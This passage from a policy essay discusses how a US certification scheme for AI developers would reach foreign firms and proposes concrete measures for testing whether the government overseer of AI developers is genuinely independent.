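The bill covers any developer operating in interstate or foreign commerce and has no separate rules for foreign companies, but a Chinese developer with no American offices or assets could ignore a fine. A badge gives the government some influence over foreign developers that want American customers, because the government can refuse to certify a company that does not let inspectors in. Congress made a similar threat in 2020 with a law barring foreign companies from US stock exchanges if the PCAOB could not inspect their auditors. China gave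 the inspectors access two years later. Refusing a badge would have less effect on a developer that gives its models away.

The EU requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in Europe whom regulators can contact. An American badge scheme could do the same and require the representative to hold enough money to pay a fine.

### How to tell whether an overseer is independent

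Formal rules are weak evidence that an overseer is independent, since the FAA had legal authority over Boeing throughout the development of the 737 MAX. We learn more from how the overseer acts when independence would hurt its own interests.

To show whether it treats large and small companies alike, the overseer could publish every serious violation it confirms, with the company's size, the penalty and the time it took to impose. If small developers usually lost their badges for skipping tests while large ones usually got corrective plans, the overseer would have to explain why.

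It should also record how often managers overrule their technical staff and in whose favor. Managers will sometimes be right, but if 18 of 20 such decisions in a year helped the developer, an outside panel should review them. Anonymous staff surveys could reveal problems that never reach a formal decision, and an outside body should publish the results so that managers cannot withhold them.

Researchers could follow the careers of staff who leave for AI companies and check whether they had been easier on their future employers than their colleagues were. The overseer should have enough experts and computing power to repeat a sample of assessments without the developer's help. Its budget should be one that neither developers nor a displeased official can cut at short notice.

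None of this would prove that the overseer would act against a developer the government depends on. The overseer could rehearse taking away such a developer's badge with the agencies involved, and publish how long they would need to switch to another model. If they needed two years, developers would know that the threat to take away their badge was not credible, but the agencies would also learn what to fix.
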